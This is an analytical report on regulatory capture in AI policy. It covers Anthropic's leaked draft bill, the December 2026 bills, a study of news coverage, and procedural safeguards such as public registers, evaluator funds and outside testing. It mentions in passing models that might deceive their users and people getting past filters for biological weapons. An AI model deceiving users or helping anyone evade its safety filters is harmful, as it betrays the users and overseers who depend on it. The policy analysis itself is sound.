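Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a longer reply after several days of criticism. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply and argues with it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on preemption and make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which came from California law.

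Cimino defended the court procedure by comparing it to how officials deal with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order without notifying the company, and argue about it afterwards. He wants the same for AI because some of its dangers are irreversible. His point about workplace law is a good one, since Anthropic chose the comparison and its own draft seems to fall short of it.

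Amodei concedes more in his December post, writing that the text on preemption was too broad and that Anthropic should not have packaged the draft to look like a complete bill. He had not read the draft himself, because he saw it as one early piece of a long process and not a serious attempt to pass a law. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies, though a company can want Congress to adopt its ideas without expecting the draft itself to pass.

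He also offers a new argument for involving the courts. In his experience, agencies that have to justify their decisions to a judge prepare better and are often stricter than agencies that can block whatever they like, which don't have to develop a rigorous procedure and may approve things too easily. He presents this as the kind of insight that comes from running an AI company, and asks safety advocates not to dismiss it as self-interest.

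The argument deserves serious consideration, but it applies poorly to Anthropic's draft. The draft would have required the Commerce Department to justify blocking a model but not allowing its release, so an overworked official could avoid the effort by doing nothing. A duty to explain both decisions would encourage rigour without favouring release. Developers also learn little about how agencies behave in court from training models, so they deserve less deference on that question than on the cost of a test.

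Anthropic may never publish a corrected draft, because Amodei isn't sure it will write legislative text again and thinks a looser framework that members of Congress can draw on may work better. He says the company will judge bills by five ideas: internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', waiting periods that slow the use of AI to build better AI, and limits on pace when safety isn't ready. He now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

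### Three bills in December 2026

By early December, Congress had stronger proposals before it than Anthropic's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who evaluates | Distinctive feature |
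|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

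None of these three serious proposals overrides stronger state laws. Less than two months earlier, in October, Cimino had warned that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass an AI law that put no constraint on regulation, so what politicians would propose had changed quickly. Cimino may still be right about what can pass. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and neither chamber has voted on any of the three.

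The SAFE AI Act, the strictest proposal, also has a weakness unrelated to company influence. Its emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Several generations of leading models could appear before the standards applied.

### What a hundred news articles can establish

SB 1047 and Anthropic's draft are two cases that became famous because they angered people. Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied a wider range of cases in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They used research and media reports to list 27 mechanisms, in five categories, by which AI companies can capture regulation. They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and avoidance of existing laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition.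 The justification the articles most often reported from companies and governments was that regulation stifles innovation.

A study like this can show that a mechanism occurs, or at least that journalists have reported it. It can also show which arguments companies use in public, and it gives researchers a shared vocabulary. The emphasis on public debate matches the interviews by Wei and colleagues, in which agenda-setting ranked first.

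A count of news articles can't show how common each mechanism of influence is, because the press doesn't cover them equally. For example, congressional offices already had Anthropic's draft on 15 October 2026, but no news article would have mentioned it. A week later, after the draft had leaked, several outlets had written about it. The company's influence on those offices was presumably greater before the leak, when nobody was criticising the text, but a count of articles would suggest it was greater afterwards.

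News articles also rarely show whether an attempt worked. A reporter can establish that a company asked a senator to delete a clause, but usually not that the clause would otherwise have survived or that the public would have been better off with it. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, an attempt counts as capture only if it leads to a harmful policy outcome. Breaking a privacy law isn't capture either, so some of the 249 instances concern a different kind of corporate power. A stronger study would start from a list of bills, including obscure ones, and trace every clause, whether or not newspapers covered it.

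### Strict rules that burden smaller rivals

Besides the worry that developers make laws too weak, some critics fear that large developers want strict laws because their smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

The economist Bruce Yandle gave this idea its usual name, "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans shut the legal shops. The two groups didn't have to conspire. R Street, a think tank that favours private governance over regulation, applies the theory to AI. In its account, safety advocates are the sincere Baptists, and leading developers are the bootleggers, who gain if regulation keeps newcomers out. R Street says developers have a motive to want such regulation because the lead has passed back and forth between five or six companies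 and the price of a model of given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023.

Suppose a yearly audit costs $20 million regardless of the developer's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. The large company might be willing to pay that much to get rid of a smaller competitor. Legislators can remove most of this effect by exempting smaller developers. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Under that threshold, the smaller company would pay nothing, though a company just above it would pay 4% of its revenue.

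Anthropic praised the exemption when it endorsed the bill, which is evidence against the bootlegger story in California. The large companies' opposition to SB 1047 is stronger evidence. If they had expected strict rules to protect them, at least some should have welcomed a bill aimed at expensive models. A rule could still hurt a particular large rival. For example, requiring developers to be able to shut down their models is hardest on a company such as Meta, which has released models for anyone to download and can't recall the copies.

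R Street also treats the cost to competitors as the main effect of safety rules and largely neglects whether the rules would prevent harm. Outside testing may be worth having even if a large developer supports it for selfish reasons. The theory gives officials a good reason to check who pays for a rule, but it doesn't justify rejecting every rule that a big company likes.

### The calls for regulation in 2026

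The heads of the three leading developers all asked for regulation in the summer of 2026. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the plans that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published within five weeks of each other. All three wanted independent outsiders to test the most powerful models before release. They also wanted a single US-led body that could set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it considered too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a release outright.

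Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He noted that people had previously accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public.

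The design of a slowdown determines whether it would favour the leader. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 100 on some scale and a rival's scores 90. If a rule lets each improve by 5 points a year, the leader stays 10 points ahead, but if it instead forbids any model above 105, the rival can catch up. The limits on AI's abilities Altman proposed in November resemble the second rule. The SAFE AI Act would allow the first kind, and Amodei's waiting periods could work like either, depending on the details.

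Public statements also cost less than lobbying and campaign spending, so it is easier for a company or its leaders to make them insincerely. Greg Brockman, who joined Altman's proposal for limits, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI. He may have changed his mind, and the incidents of 2026 gave him reason to. Amodei says that Anthropic paid for efforts to counter the fund.

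### Telling the motives apart

A developer may say it supports "sensible regulation" whether it wants weak rules, wants to shut out rivals or is sincerely worried about safety. Its other behavior will probably differ depending on its motive.

| Observation | Wants weak rules | Wants to shut out rivals | Is sincerely worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in private | Milder than in public | Costs that small firms can't bear | Much the same as in public |
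| Exemptions for small firms | Has no strong view | Resists them | Accepts them if small firms pose little danger |
| Clauses that cost it more than its rivals | Opposes them | Opposes them | Supports some of them |
| Stricter rules become politically possible | Keeps to its old proposal | Backs only those that hurt rivals more | Asks for more |

Anthropic's leaked draft is unusually useful here because the company did not expect the public to read it. Amodei had publicly called for an agency that could block a release outright, but under the draft, the agency would first have to ask a court and meet a demanding test. The difference is large enough to count as evidence that the company wanted milder rules than it advertised, although Amodei insists that Anthropic asks for the same things everywhere, and a lawyer might describe both arrangements as a power to block.

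However, the draft's provisions on security and on automated AI research went beyond the FRONTIER Act and would have burdened Anthropic considerably, since AI already does much of the company's research. The draft also shows little sign of an attempt to shut out rivals, because evaluators who certify themselves would be cheap, which helps small developers as much as large ones.

The timing is harder to interpret. Anthropic was still circulating the draft after the summer's incidents had made stricter rules more popular, which fits the first column of the table. But Amodei had already called publicly for a slowdown in September, before the leak. He made firmer promises in December, after the backlash and the appearance of stronger bills, so they could reflect conviction, embarrassment or a wish to influence bills that may pass anyway.

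The SAFE AI Act is a better test because it includes evaluators inside companies and limits on the growth of capabilities, both of which Amodei says he wants. Anthropic could support those clauses, or it could call them premature and propose amendments that make them ineffective. Its support would mean most if the bill came close to passing, since a company risks very little by praising a bill it expects to fail.

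## Procedures that keep strict options open

Strict safety measures will always cost developers money, but officials can change what they ask developers and who checks the answers. Governments have tried most of the procedures below when regulating pollution, chemicals or finance. Few have tried them on AI, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

### Asking only whether it can be done

A developer asked whether a measure is "practical" will tend to weigh the cost against the developer's own share of the benefit. An official can avoid this by asking the developer only whether anyone could carry out the measure, and how. The developer would still supply cost figures, since it has the best ones, but the authority would check them and decide whether the measure is worth having.

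In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended a similar distinction between assessing a risk scientifically and deciding what to do about it. It advised against giving the two jobs to separate organisations, because assessors need to know which decision they are informing. Engineers likewise need to know how thorough a test has to be, so the authority should describe specific versions of the test, such as 5 days or 20, and ask them about each.

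Listing a proposal's assumptions also helps. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for five American proposals, including SB 1047 and OpenAI's own approach to risk. A law on outside testing, for example, depends on there being enough qualified testers and on their tests being able to find the danger. An official can investigate each assumption separately, which is easier than judging whether the whole law is feasible. Most of the five proposals depend on skilled people, so training more of them would make several strict measures more feasible.

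None of this stops a developer from exaggerating. If it can no longer object that a measure isn't worth the money, it may say that the measure is impossible.

### A register of rejected options

Strict options often disappear in phone calls or committee drafts that the public never sees. An authority could prevent this by entering each serious option in a public register before it consults industry. If it later dropped one, it would have to record who objected, their grounds and cost data, and what would make the option feasible. Researchers could then study the measures that nobody tried, which are missing from the pollution record.

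American environmental law had a similar procedure. From 1978 to 2025, federal rules told agencies to evaluate all reasonable alternatives to a project and explain briefly why they had eliminated others. Agencies could avoid this by defining a project's purpose so narrowly that only one option qualified. In 1997 a federal appeals court faulted the Army Corps of Engineers for considering only single reservoirs to supply two groups of customers in Illinois, when two separate sources might have worked.

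AI policy is far from having such a register. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Outsiders could not see which measures it had chosen or rejected.

### Making the objector prove it

Under the EU's new emissions rule and Australia's messaging standard, a company that can't meet the strict requirement has to show why. This matters most when officials don't know what a measure costs. In the earlier example, a measure worth $25 million would cost $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50 million, and there is an even chance that the developer has never worked out which. If the developer says nothing, the regulator drops the measure and the public gains nothing.

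Suppose the regulator instead adopts the measure unless the developer proves that it costs more than $25 million. A developer that knows its cost is $30 million or more will prove it and be exempt. One with a cost of $10 million or $20 million has to comply, for a net benefit of $15 million or $5 million. The average gain over all five costs is $4 million. But developers that don't know their costs also have to comply, at an average loss of $5 million. If half of the developers know their costs, the public loses half a million dollars on average.

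The new burden of proof therefore helps only if it leads developers to estimate their costs. If they all did, the average gain would be the full $4 million. They would have good reason to, because a high estimate would now exempt them from the rule, whereas under the old procedure they could avoid it by staying silent.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to outside evaluators who request information. A company that objects to a request would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would decide between them. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for large online platforms. If the information never arrives, the evaluator could report insufficient evidence, so a company couldn't pass by withholding it. Brundage and colleagues would go further and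 have auditors draw negative conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do.

A large company can still meet its burden of proof by submitting hundreds of pages that nobody has time to check, and a page limit would help with this. A small company may be unable to afford to prove its case, even when it is right, so free engineering advice would help there.

### Exemptions that expire

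Some measures that are infeasible today will be feasible in three years, as with ethylene oxide in hospitals. An exemption with an end date excuses a company for now without dropping the measure.

One large trial of this approach involved methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had to stop using it by 2005, except where users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments had to apply for time-limited exemptions, a committee of technical experts reviewed the applications, and applicants had to show that they were looking for substitutes. The American exemption fell from about 9,500 tonnes in 2005 to about 230 in 2016, its last year, though some growers could probably have switched sooner.

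Under the EU's rules on hazardous substances in electronics, most exemptions last up to five years, but if a company applies for renewal in time, its exemption continues until the European Commission decides. This means a slow decision helps the company. To avoid this, an exemption from an AI rule should lapse unless somebody renews it. It should probably last months rather than years, given how quickly developers replace their models. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which evaluators start with what they can already measure reliably and further duties follow as the methods improve.

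### Trials at one company

A regulator can also try a disputed measure at a single company, much as NHTSA tried antilock brakes on about 200 trucks. Something like a trial of deep outside access is already under way at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, began work in October with access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings.

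It is now hard to claim that such access is impossible. But Anthropic volunteered and set the terms, so a regulator can't infer from the arrangement how much access would burden a less willing developer. A better trial would use a developer chosen at random, which could be relieved of some other duty in return. The organisers would define failure beforehand and record staff hours, delays, refused requests and leaks.

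Even a successful trial can mislead. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A trial of testing just before release might go smoothly and still miss that kind of problem. If a measure's main drawback is that it makes a company fall behind rivals, a trial at one company also can't show how the measure would work.

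### What 76 experts thought

Officials can also ask people who would not have to pay for a measure. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination to take a survey in 2024, and 76 completed it. Respondents said how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk. They could instead mark a measure "not feasible" if they thought the science or technology was too immature. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

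Eight measures did well both in the ratings and in these combinations. For each one, the table shows the range across risks in how many respondents thought it would work.

| Measure | Agreed it would reduce the risk | Considered it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Outside audit before release | 62–87% | 98% |
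| Outside review of the company's own tests | 63–83% | 97% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | 99% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% | 99% |
| Filtering of dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% | 98% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% | 97% |

At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures feasible. Identity checks on customers drew the most doubt, with 9% calling them infeasible, followed by techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, at 8%. The halt is the most striking entry in the table, because it is about as strict as a safety measure can be, yet hardly anyone thought it technically impossible.

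The feasibility scores are probably too high, though. Respondents had to take an extra step to call a measure infeasible, and the 24 who wrote comments on feasibility were more sceptical than the percentages suggest. Several doubted, for example, that anyone could forecast a model's risks before training it. Uuk and colleagues also chose the measures partly on whether some companies already used them, which favours feasible ones. The survey left out cost.

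The respondents' backgrounds matter too, since about 41% worked in academia and 39% for nonprofits. Industry made up 17% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. Three of the paper's six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Still, the 2% who called outside audits infeasible amount to one or two people, so most of the six industry respondents probably thought audits were possible. An official can reasonably ask a developer who disagrees to explain what the respondents overlooked.

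### Government engineers

A government with enough engineers can test a developer's claim itself. Brundage and colleagues put the UK's AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The American centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million. At half a million dollars per person-year, the full amount would pay for 20 people.

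According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the American centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the centre will soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

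A government centre can thus lose its independence without any developer lobbying it. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give this centre more money and support. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. Money alone won't be enough. A duty to publish would at least let outsiders see when the centre's engineers disagreed with a developer.

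### Licensed evaluators, and who pays them

Several American states want private evaluators to do part of this work. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws passed by October 2026. California will license evaluators but won't require developers to use them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five evaluators. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly audits from 2028, conducted by auditors financially independent of them.

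Developers mostly choose their own evaluators, and often pay them. Banks did the same with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that developers pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. The fund's administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, while a separately governed body would license them. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess. Some of the people making this proposal work for organisations in the evaluation business, which would grow under it. But the basic design already exists in American finance, where companies pay a compulsory fee to support the body that oversees their auditors.

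An experiment in India provides the best evidence that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat that had to hire pollution auditors. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the central pool may not explain the whole effect. A chimney reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its users.

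The fund would need very little money by the companies' standards. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more. At that price, assessing six developers twice a year would cost at least $12 million, which is more than the American government centre's budget.

It would matter more who could cut off the money. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, through a trust that started with $130 million. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on Meta to add more. A fee set by law avoids this problem, though companies can lobby over the law. American drug companies have paid for the review of their products since 1992, and they negotiate the terms with the regulator every five years.

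### Public interest groups in the room

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed another remedy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would let a public interest group see all the information the regulator has, join its negotiations with companies, and take companies to court as the regulator can. A company that had won over the regulator would then have to win over the group as well. Under this rule, a consumer group would have attended the EU's private workshops with model developers and could have questioned the developers' claims about feasibility.

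Companies could also try to win over the group. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for its place. They also recognised that a group that refuses every compromise could wreck useful cooperation between companies and regulators.

Trade unions, which play a similar part in workplace safety, provide some evidence. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that OSHA inspected unionised workplaces more often than others and fined them more heavily. That result is about enforcement, so it doesn't show that a third party would improve the rules themselves.

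Public interest groups also need money to take part. In the earlier example, an analyst needed 70 hours to read the companies' comments on one rule, which would cost $7,000 at $100 an hour. California's utilities regulator awards money to groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions, and the utilities' customers cover the cost. This lets groups hire experts, but they have to wait for the money. The regulator also decides whose contribution was substantial, so a group may avoid arguments it dislikes. The Federal Trade Commission ran a similar program in the 1970s. Critics complained that it mostly funded groups that agreed with the agency's staff, and Congress restricted it in 1980.

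Disclosure is much less burdensome. The EU's AI standards committee, for example, could make every consultant name any recent client that the standard would affect. The EU already asks this of consultancies that lobby, through its lobbying register. Some consultants' contracts forbid naming clients, but those consultants could still advise the committee without helping to write the standard.

### One proposal from start to finish

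In an invented example, a regulator wants outsiders to test major new models before release. Before talking to any company, it enters three versions of the proposal in its register, with 5, 20 and 40 business days of testing. Everyone then has 30 days to object and another 30 to supply evidence. If nobody supplies any, the 20-day version goes ahead. One developer raises five objections to that version.

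| Objection | Evidence the regulator demands | Result of the check | Entry in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers could leak the model | The type of access that worries the developer, and the best alternative it can offer | Government engineers agree about remote access but consider work on site safe enough | Remote access rejected, on-site access accepted |
| There aren't enough testers | The offers it made to testers, with the time and fee | Enough qualified firms exist for everything except biological weapons | Nine-month exemption for biological tests |
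| It would cost $6 million per model | Staff records from its last outside test | An independent accountant estimates $2 million | Both figures |
| Every repair would restart the 20 days | Dates of repairs to its last three models | The developer is right | Testers recheck only the repair and whatever it may have affected |
| Rivals would launch first | None, because this isn't about whether testing can be done | No check needed | An argument for binding every developer |

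The developer disputes the $2 million estimate, so an evaluator who had no part in it reviews it and raises it to $2.5 million. A consumer group that has seen the confidential evidence asks for 40 days. The regulator decides that the benefit of 20 days clearly exceeds the cost, but that nobody has shown what another 20 days would add. It records the 40-day version as "not yet justified", publishes the group's dissent, and arranges a 40-day trial at one developer.

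The developer has improved the rule twice, on remote access and on repairs, but hasn't removed the strict option. A year later the regulator adds the actual cost to the register. Officials will trust the developer's next forecast less if the cost was $2.4 million, and their accountant less if it was $6 million. Developers who expect their forecasts to be checked this way have a reason to give honest figures the first time.

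### Delay, secrecy and the new judges

This procedure takes months, and delaying a strict measure can suit a company as well as rejecting it. American environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average in the 2010s, which would be far too slow for AI. Deadlines help only if the strict option takes effect when somebody misses one. If a danger is urgent, the regulator could impose the measure for a few months and hear objections afterwards. Sometimes the measure will be a bad one, so this makes sense only when waiting would be worse.

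Developers will also say that proof of their costs would reveal trade secrets. Companies negotiating a merger have the same problem, and they often use *clean teams*, whose members can study confidential papers but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and publishing a statement of the result and its limits. The public would then have to trust the people who saw the full report, which is a drawback, but a smaller one than having to trust the developer alone.

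Some details would help attackers, such as how to get past a filter on biological weapons, and nobody should publish those. But a developer could also cite that risk to hide an embarrassing result. METR has dealt with this by reading the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and saying publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. A register could likewise record each missing passage and who outside the company has checked it.

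AI evaluators could be captured too. The pool is small, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that many evaluators share social circles and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. They suggest slipping test cases with known answers into evaluators' ordinary work and having the oversight body recheck a random sample of assessments. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit.

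They also note that auditors in other fields usually try not to earn more than 10 or 15% of their fees from one client. An auditor whose only clients were six large AI developers, each paying an equal share, would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is over the limit. A common fund would remove this dependence, but developers could then lobby the fund's administrator for lenient evaluators. The administrator could prevent that by assigning qualified evaluators by lot.
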